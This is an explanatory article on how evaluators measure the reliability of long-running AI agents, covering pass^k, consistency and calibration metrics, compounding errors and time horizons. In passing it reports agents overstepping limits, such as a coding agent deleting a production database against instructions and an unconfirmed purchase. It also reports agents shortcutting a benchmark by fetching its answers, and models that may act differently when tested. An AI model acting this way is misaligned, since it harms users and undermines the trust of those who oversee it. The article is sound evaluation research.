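# Measuring the reliability of long-running AI agents before deployment, and which evaluations predict real-world risk

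## What is being predicted, and from what

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. The same model that answers messages as a chatbot can, as an agent, search files, run commands, fill in forms and spend money. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, agents pursue their goals "with little to no human oversight". The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes making plans and working through steps with uncertain outcomes. Some agents now work for hours or days before anyone looks at the result.

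Before releasing an agent, a developer wants to know how often it will fail in use, and how badly. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the developer gives the agent tasks, records what it does and counts the failures. Using that count to predict what will happen after release is harder than it looks, and the terms need to be defined first.

### One task from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlines a customer-service task that has all the parts. A frustrated customer wants a refund, and the agent must handle the request within the shop's rules. Suppose the item is an $80 lamp that arrived broken.

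A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. The scaffold first gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, here one each for fetching the refund policy, verifying the customer's identity, issuing a refund and sending a confirmation. When the model writes a tool call in the right format, the scaffold executes it and feeds the result back as new text. The model then writes its next output, and the loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. Changing the scaffold changes the agent even if the model stays the same, so Anthropic tests the two together.

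In a test like this, a second language model often plays the customer, who complains about the lamp. The agent asks for the order number, verifies the customer's identity, reads the policy, refunds $80, sends the confirmation and explains what it has done. A run is one such attempt from first step to last. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and returned result.

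A grader then decides whether the run went well. The grader may be a program, a language model or a person, and Anthropic's sketch uses several at once. One program checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, which matters because an agent can tell a customer that the money is on its way when no refund exists. Another searches the trajectory for the identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and the confirmation. A third enforces a limit of ten turns. A language model with a written rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up.

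If the agent instead skips the identity check and sends $80 to somebody who has stolen the order number, the ticket still closes and the refund still goes through. A grader that looked only at the database would record a success. Evaluators therefore need to measure the success rate (the share of runs in which the agent completes the task) separately from the failure rate (the share of runs that contain a defined failure). The failure rate omits failures that nobody thought to define.

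Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a public set of customer-service tests, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the grader expected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the earlier τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. A published failure rate is the share of attempts that a grader marked as failures, so its accuracy depends on the grader's.

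An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks and the rules for grading them. A suite for customer support might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations. A refund takes minutes, but the same terms apply to an agent that spends two days rewriting part of a large program. Its trajectory may contain hundreds of tool calls, and the grader has far more to check.

### Exposure, rate and severity

Risk, in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Rabanser and colleagues make this a product, following a classical formulation by Kaplan and Garrick: the chance that a run breaks a rule, times the expected severity when it does. That gives the risk of one run. For an agent in general use the number of runs has to come in as well:

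expected harm per week = runs per week × failure rate × average severity of a failure

Severity needs a unit, such as money, hours of repair work or points on a scale. Two incidents from 2025 show how much severity can vary. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought groceries for $31.43 without asking him to confirm. Replit's coding agent deleted an entire production database, although its instructions forbade such changes. A bare failure count would record each incident as one failure.

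Multiplying the factors together also hides whether losses are small and frequent or large and rare. An agent that wastes $40 in 1 run of 1,000 has the same expected loss, four cents a run, as one that loses $40,000 in 1 run of a million. Over 2 million runs a week, though, the first produces about 2,000 losses of $40 and the second about two losses of $40,000. Safety engineers keep frequency and severity separate for this reason. The US aviation regulator, for instance, sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, regardless of how the average flight goes. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

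Exposure is the factor that a developer can set directly. In a staged release, the developer gives a model first to a few monitored users, then to more if no serious problem appears. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work autonomously for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, added safeguards and then restored limited access. However, low exposure also means that rare failures take longer to appear. If an agent fails harmfully in 1 run of 20,000 and its first users start 2,000 runs a week, it will fail about once in ten weeks, so a first month without failures is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

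### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

Suppose that same agent goes into general use and people start 2 million runs a week, of which about 100 will contain a harmful failure. Before release, the developer tested it on a suite of 200 tasks, running each task once. The chance that a single run contains no harmful failure is 19,999/20,000, so the chance that all 200 runs contain none is (19,999/20,000)^200, or about 99%, and the agent almost certainly passes.

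Much worse agents often pass as well:

| Harmful failure rate | Harmful failures per week in 2 million runs | Chance of none in 200 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 37% |

The first difficulty is that serious failures are rare, so a test suite of ordinary size will usually contain none of them. An agent that would do harm ten thousand times a week can still have a better than one-in-three chance of passing a test without a failure. Larger samples help, up to a point. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model answers large samples of past conversations with real users. In the company's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations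 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

Errors also compound over a run. If the agent in the refund task opens the wrong order at its second step, it can carry out every later step correctly and still pay the wrong person. Each action looks fine on its own. OpenAI saw this pattern in its long-running model, where a series of acceptable-looking steps could add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. In a longer run, the agent has more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake has more time to spread. The failure rate on ten-minute tasks may therefore poorly predict the failure rate on two-day tasks, even for the same agent with the same tools.

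The figures in the table assume that a test run is as likely to fail as a run in real use, and that runs are independent of each other. The first assumption is often false. If an agent fails only when two customers share a name, and no task in the suite includes two such customers, the agent will pass every time, however often the suite is repeated. A suite can also make failure look more likely than it is in real use, if its designers have filled it with situations that provoke failure.

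Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why most test suites offer little evidence about how often a failure will occur in use, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full study of OpenAI's replay method. The tasks cover too few of the things people do. Designers pick prompts because they are difficult or likely to cause trouble, which distorts the sample. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap", and cites a study of models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

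### Ranking, direction and rate

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces test suites to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, needed a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. It gave every team the same problem and the same public data, then scored their systems on data they had not seen. A benchmark in this tradition has a leaderboard to show whose system is more capable. Test suites were only later used to forecast harm, and companies and governments now base highly consequential decisions about model releases partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

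A developer may want any of three forecasts from an evaluation suite. The first is a ranking of how well several agents will do in use, which is all a buyer needs to choose between them. The second is a direction, meaning whether a given failure will become more or less common when a new model replaces the last one. The third is a rate, such as 5 harmful failures per 100,000 runs. Of the three, only the rate can be used in the formula for risk or to estimate how many incidents to expect each week.

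The best evidence that old-style benchmarks work concerns how they rank models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main contest in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, using the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will err on other images.

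Agent rankings may be less stable than that. An essay on the science of benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that language-model suites combine many different tasks into one ranking, and that adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging an agent leaderboard by how well an agent's rank on the suite correlates with its rank on tasks outside it. The mildest version of this check holds back some of the suite's own scenarios. Passing that version is uninformative because the held-back scenarios come from the same source as the rest.

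Predicting the direction of change from an old model to a new one is, in practice, a different test from ranking many agents. A leaderboard can have a high correlation across twenty agents and still put two neighbours in the wrong order, and successive models from one developer are often neighbours. Leaderboards also usually rank agents by success, whereas a release decision may depend on one kind of failure. Williams and colleagues score direction separately for each kind of misbehaviour, and they call predicting an accurate rate the most ambitious goal.

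In an invented example, an old model fails in 4% of runs on a suite full of provoking situations, and a new one fails in 2%. In ordinary use, the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. The suite ranks the two models correctly and gets the direction of the change right, including the halving. But a developer who took the 2% as a forecast for ordinary use would expect 40,000 harmful failures in 2 million runs of the new model, when there would be 100.

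A forecast can also be close to the true failure rate but wrong about whether the new model is an improvement. Suppose the old model fails in 1 run of 20,000, the forecast for the new one is 1 in 25,000, and the true rate turns out to be 1 in 16,000. The forecast is off by a factor of less than 1.6, which is good for a rare event, but it implied that the failure would become less common when it actually became more common.

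## Reliability as distinct from success rate

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period and under stated conditions. Applying this definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure, a description of the demands the system will face, and limits on its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents have none of these yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, users can ask it for almost anything, and the websites and databases around it keep changing.

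As a working definition, an agent is reliable if it gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes, fails in ways people can foresee, and does limited damage when it fails. An agent with a respectable success rate can still be poor at any of these.

### Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time

Evaluators who run each task several times use two summary figures with confusingly similar names. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

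pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits a programmer who can ask for ten versions of a function and keep whichever one passes the tests. A refund desk needs pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, because each customer gets only one run. For a whole suite, evaluators calculate either metric for each task and average over the tasks.

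Suppose two agents each average 70% on a suite of 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 70 tasks every time and never solves the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task.

| | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B | 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |

Agent B can complete every task in the suite but is reliable on almost none of them. A developer who published only the success rate would report the same number for both agents.

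Most real agents fall between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on τ-bench's retail tasks 61% of the time on one run and 25% of the time on all eight runs. With the same 61% success rate, an agent like A would have a pass^8 of 61%, and an agent like B would have a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or about 2%.

An unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs of a task, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimated pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 51%, but with few runs that method overstates pass^3 on average. In general, c successes in n runs give an estimate of C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An evaluator who wants pass^8 therefore has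 to run every task at least eight times.

More recent agents are still far less reliable than a refund desk would want. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, from the data company Toloka, tested 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, with a pass^5 of 52%, and its score rose only to about 60% under Toloka's most generous scoring. GPT-5.5 looks more like A than B on these tasks, since most of the tasks it failed counted as failures however Toloka counted the runs.

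### Twelve measurements

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency (which includes whether repeated runs agree), robustness, predictability and safety. They split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores, averaged over two suites, among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's live dashboard.

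| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools break | 0.81–1.00 |
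| | Environment | Success when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Success when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes against failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Squared error of stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
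| | Harm severity | Seriousness of the broken rules | 0.39–0.88 |

For outcome consistency, the evaluator finds the share of successful runs for each task, p̂, and computes

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, whether success or failure. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Agent A scores 1.00. Agent B's true score is 0.16, but measuring it with five runs per task would give about 0.33, because some tasks will have five matching outcomes by chance. (The expected excess is 4p(1 − p)/K for success probability p and K runs.) Even an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20, so that is the realistic minimum.

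The formula corrects an error in the preprint, which gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. As a result, an agent that failed once in five runs looked as erratic as one that failed twice. Four readers independently found the error.

Calibration asks whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. The evaluator sorts the runs into bands by stated confidence and computes

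calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in band b − mean confidence in band b|

where n_b is the number of runs in band b and N is the total. An agent can do well here and still be no help in deciding which runs to check. If it states 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is the same for the failures as for the successes. Discrimination captures this. Take every possible pair of one successful and one failed run:

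discrimination = share of pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence

Confidence scores that carry no information give 0.5.

Harm severity covers only the tasks in which the agent broke a rule. Each gets a weight for its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high), and

harm severity score = 1 − mean weight among tasks with a violation

Excluding tasks without violations from the harm severity score keeps them from diluting the serious violations, but it also means that a very compliant agent's score is based on very few cases. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a suite of research questions, shows compliance of at least 98% for every agent and harm severity scores of either 0.50 or 1.00. This pattern suggests that each agent committed only a handful of violations, too few to estimate how severe a typical one would be.

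### What fifteen agents scored

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest dates from May 2026, so today's flagship models are missing. Each attempted 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, turning off randomness in the model's output where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, the researchers injected tool faults or changed the data format. After each run, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o graded the trajectories for broken rules.

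In GAIA, the agents could open a file that contained the correct answers, and in many runs they went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The group blocked access to both before producing the final results.

Success rates, averaged over the two suites, range from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA.

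Progress was uneven between two successive OpenAI models. On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 60.3% on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page to 79.5% on Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 and compliance fell from 0.95 to 0.94. Consistency also depends heavily on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

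The highest outcome consistency of any agent is 0.87. The formula implies that, across five runs under identical conditions, outcomes differed on between 14% and 20% of tasks. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them.

Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, is the weakest result for anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a person. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeds on 79.2% of GAIA questions and 80.8% of airline tasks, the best average of the fifteen agents, but its discrimination score is 0.54. Reviewing the cases in which it reported the least confidence would catch few more errors than reviewing the same number at random.

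### When the tasks get longer

Each GAIA run had to finish within ten minutes, and each airline run within five. Khanal and colleagues tested much longer work. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four equal groups by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (more than 2 hours). Ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, then levelled off at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones.

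Models that were close on shorter tasks sometimes came apart on longer ones:

| Model | Short | Medium | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 54.5% |

Khanal and colleagues emphasise rank reversals between medium and very long tasks, such as Qwen3 32B dropping from fifth to seventh and Llama 3.3 70B climbing from eighth to sixth. But the margins of error in the middle of the table are about 9 points either way, and most of the models that swapped places there are separated by less than that. (The paper's text has Llama 3.3 70B recovering to third or fourth, which its figures contradict.) The comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B is more convincing. Qwen3 30B leads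 by 3 points on medium tasks, which could easily be chance, but trails by 20 points on very long ones, which is too large a gap to be chance. The medium-task results would therefore give a buyer little basis for choosing between them, despite the large difference on very long tasks.

The paper's "reliability ranking" actually ranks models by single-run success on very long tasks. It shows that success on short tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones, but it does not show which models repeat their results. The type of task matters at least as much as its length. On a score that gives partial credit, programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

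The study also tries to detect agents that drift from a sensible plan into incoherent activity mid-run. For each stretch of about five tool calls, it computes the entropy of the tools used, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of the calls. The entropy is zero if the agent keeps using one tool and rises as it uses a more varied mix. A run counts as a "meltdown" when the entropy passes 1.711 bits and is rising. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 4% of short runs and 19% of very long ones, and MiniMax M2.5 in 4% and 13%. Most of the weaker models never did. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious plans, which they sometimes lose control of.

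The 19% is weak evidence of collapse, because an agent that is working well can also set off the alarm. Three different tools used equally often have an entropy of 1.585 bits, so a run can cross the threshold only by using at least four different tools in quick succession. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests would do that. The alarm would also miss an agent stuck repeating one call, which has an entropy of zero. The same study has better evidence in a simpler count, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had finished even the first part of the task. That share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

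### An agent that fails every time

An agent can be consistent because it nearly always fails, which is awkward for any definition of reliability that puts weight on consistency. In the Princeton study, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model tested, answered 12.9% of the GAIA questions correctly, while Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2%. Both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

The second agent is not reliable under the engineers' definition, but consistent failures like its own are easier to find in testing. A refund agent might skip the identity check whenever the customer volunteers an order number. A tester who tries that situation once will see the failure, and the developer can block refunds until the check has gone through. If the agent instead skips the check at random in 1 run of 20, five test runs have only a 23% chance of revealing the problem. The same block would fix it,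 but the developer has to know that the block is needed.

The advantage depends on finding the failure before other people do. Rabanser and colleagues point out that somebody who guessed a booking reference could exploit this kind of shortcut. The attack would work every time against an agent that always takes the shortcut. A consistent flaw that the tests miss will also affect every customer in the same situation, whereas a random one would affect only a few.

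Consistency makes an agent easier to guard only when someone can predict which tasks it will fail, and how. Claude 3 Haiku does not really offer this advantage. Outcome consistency records only success or failure, so an agent that failed a task in five different ways would still get full marks. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.55 for taking actions in the same order, the third lowest score. Its calibration was 0.38, so its stated confidence gave little warning of its failures. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports compliance of 0.36 on the airline tasks, meaning that it broke at least one rule in nearly two-thirds of them.

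### How much the scores add to the success rate

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish reliability from capability because imperfect agents with the same success rate can fail either on a fixed set of tasks, which a developer can exclude, or unpredictably. The researchers accept that the distinction would disappear for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be consistent, robust and perfectly calibrated, but no current agent is close to that. Agents A and B show that this argument is right in principle.

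Several of the metrics change with the success rate for purely arithmetical reasons. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time cannot have a true outcome consistency below 0.81, however its failures are spread. The problem is more serious for calibration. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved markedly in recent models, but also that every agent was overconfident on the airline tasks. When an agent is overconfident throughout, its calibration gap equals its average confidence minus its success rate. On those tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had success rates of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5%, and calibration scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89. Those figures imply an average confidence of roughly 88%, 88% and 91%. The agents' confidence seems to have stayed about the same while their success rates rose.

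A metric from Khanal and colleagues has a similar problem. It divides the variance in success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones, and they read a high value as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so MiniMax M2.5's fall from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones would by itself multiply the variance by 2.4. The reported value is 2.6, so here the metric adds little information beyond the success rates.

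The overall reliability score can hide large differences in success rate. On GAIA, one agent answers 25.7% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 76.2%, yet both score 0.82 for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues advise looking at the individual metrics rather than relying on the overall score, and leaving out metrics that do not suit the job. For example, a brainstorming tool should not give the same answer every time.

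Some of the metrics no longer separate agents. On the fault test, 11 of the 15 agents score 0.97 or more, possibly because the test is easy. Rabanser and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that agents handle technical failures gracefully. But although their code sketch gives each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, it retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has about an 80% chance of never encountering a fault. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents face in use, and they call for suites that can generate harsher ones.

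They also acknowledge that they tested one scaffold per suite, and that reliability over sessions of hours or days still needs study. None of the twelve metrics gives a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task given that it hasn't failed so far. A developer would need that rate to extrapolate from a ten-minute result to a two-day job.

The largest gap is the lack of evidence linking the scores to what happens after release. Rabanser and colleagues match three known incidents, including the Replit database deletion and the unauthorised Operator purchase, to metrics that could have given a warning. They conclude that testing could have identified every one of these weaknesses in advance. But they made the matches knowing what had gone wrong, and with twelve metrics to choose from, they were very likely to find one that fit. A severity test might have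 caught Replit's agent before it deleted a production database, but only if the test suite had included a database that the agent could delete. Checking the claim would require scoring a set of agents before release and then seeing whether the low scorers caused more incidents per million runs. Rabanser and colleagues report no incident rates for any of their 15 agents, and they recommend using the metrics alongside human oversight and monitoring.

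## Failures that compound over a long task

A developer who has tested an agent on ten-minute tasks and wants to give it a two-day job needs a rule for getting from one to the other. The simplest rule treats the job as a chain of steps, every one of which has to go right. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake, then

chance of completing n steps = p^n

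An agent with a 99.9% chance of success at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If p is the agent's chance of getting each step right, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps without a mistake when p is 99%, 693 steps when p is 99.9%, and 6,931 steps when p is 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the agent can complete half the time ten times longer. This is encouraging for people building larger models, but it makes forecasting difficult because a tiny error in measuring p becomes a large error in the predicted length. An agent with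 a p of 99.9% has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in a 200-step test, and that result wouldn't distinguish it from an agent with a p of 99.99%.

The formula also assumes that p is the same at every step and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and the ones they don't correct can change the odds of success at later steps.

### Recovery and self-inflicted confusion

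If an agent makes an error on 1 step in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. If it notices and undoes nine out of ten errors, only 1 step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps without lasting damage rises to 90%. How much an agent can recover depends on the task as well as the model. An agent whose program fails its tests gets an error message and can try again, but an agent that sends money to the wrong customer may not be able to get it back.

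Newer models are better at recovering from failed actions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed a random sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

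Sinha and colleagues studied the opposite effect, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They wanted a task so easy that only its length could make it hard. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. They marked a turn as correct if the model had updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake could not by itself lower the scores for later turns.

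Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result. Qwen3 32B started well above that, so its accuracy fell as the task went on.

A model's accuracy could fall over a long conversation because of the conversation's length or because of the errors in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, which contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, but this loss shrank as models got larger and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, and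 adding more lowered it further. Larger models were no better protected against this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue a text plausibly will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer in their history was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer to those answers. For models without this reasoning, deleting old history helped, but telling them to check their work helped only partly. Since the scaffold controls how much history is included in the model's input, two agents built on the same model can differ in how much an early error affects their later work.

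Reasoning models also managed far more additions in a single turn. At a pass mark of 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n formula, that is about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. All of these are 2025 models. Adding numbers is also easier than most work, because the order makes no difference and a model can split up the sum.

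A good score on the running-total task doesn't guarantee success at office work, where an agent chooses among many actions and can sometimes undo them. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a related result for older web-browsing agents, whose success rate fell from 40–50% to under 10% when the same task came after a long history of other interactions. This was mostly because the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

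A per-step success rate measured from a clean start may be wrong for hour 20 of a run, even if the step is identical.

### The time horizon

Counting steps is impractical for most real jobs, because one agent may take 30 actions to do the same work that another does in 300. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

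Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and involves making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. They timed skilled contractors on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and each run was scored as a success or a failure.

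For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

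An agent's 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in their study, o3, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes.

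Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later reached a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models. A buyer who needed an 80% success rate would therefore have seen little progress, even though the model ranked first at 50%.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. The margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. A research note by METR (2026) shows that the estimate was also sensitive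 to modelling choices. Leaving out the tasks that had been made public cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the model's occasional failures on those tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, or about four if nobody completed the task and a researcher had to guess. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a set of METR's own software tasks. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes an experienced employee an hour could therefore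 count as a day's work on METR's scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It adds that the horizon does not cover other kinds of work or the messy tasks that make up most jobs. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

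METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds new tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the old suite and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks help address the lack of failures at the top of the scale, but a suite of longer programming tasks would still have revealed little about how models handle open-ended work like this.

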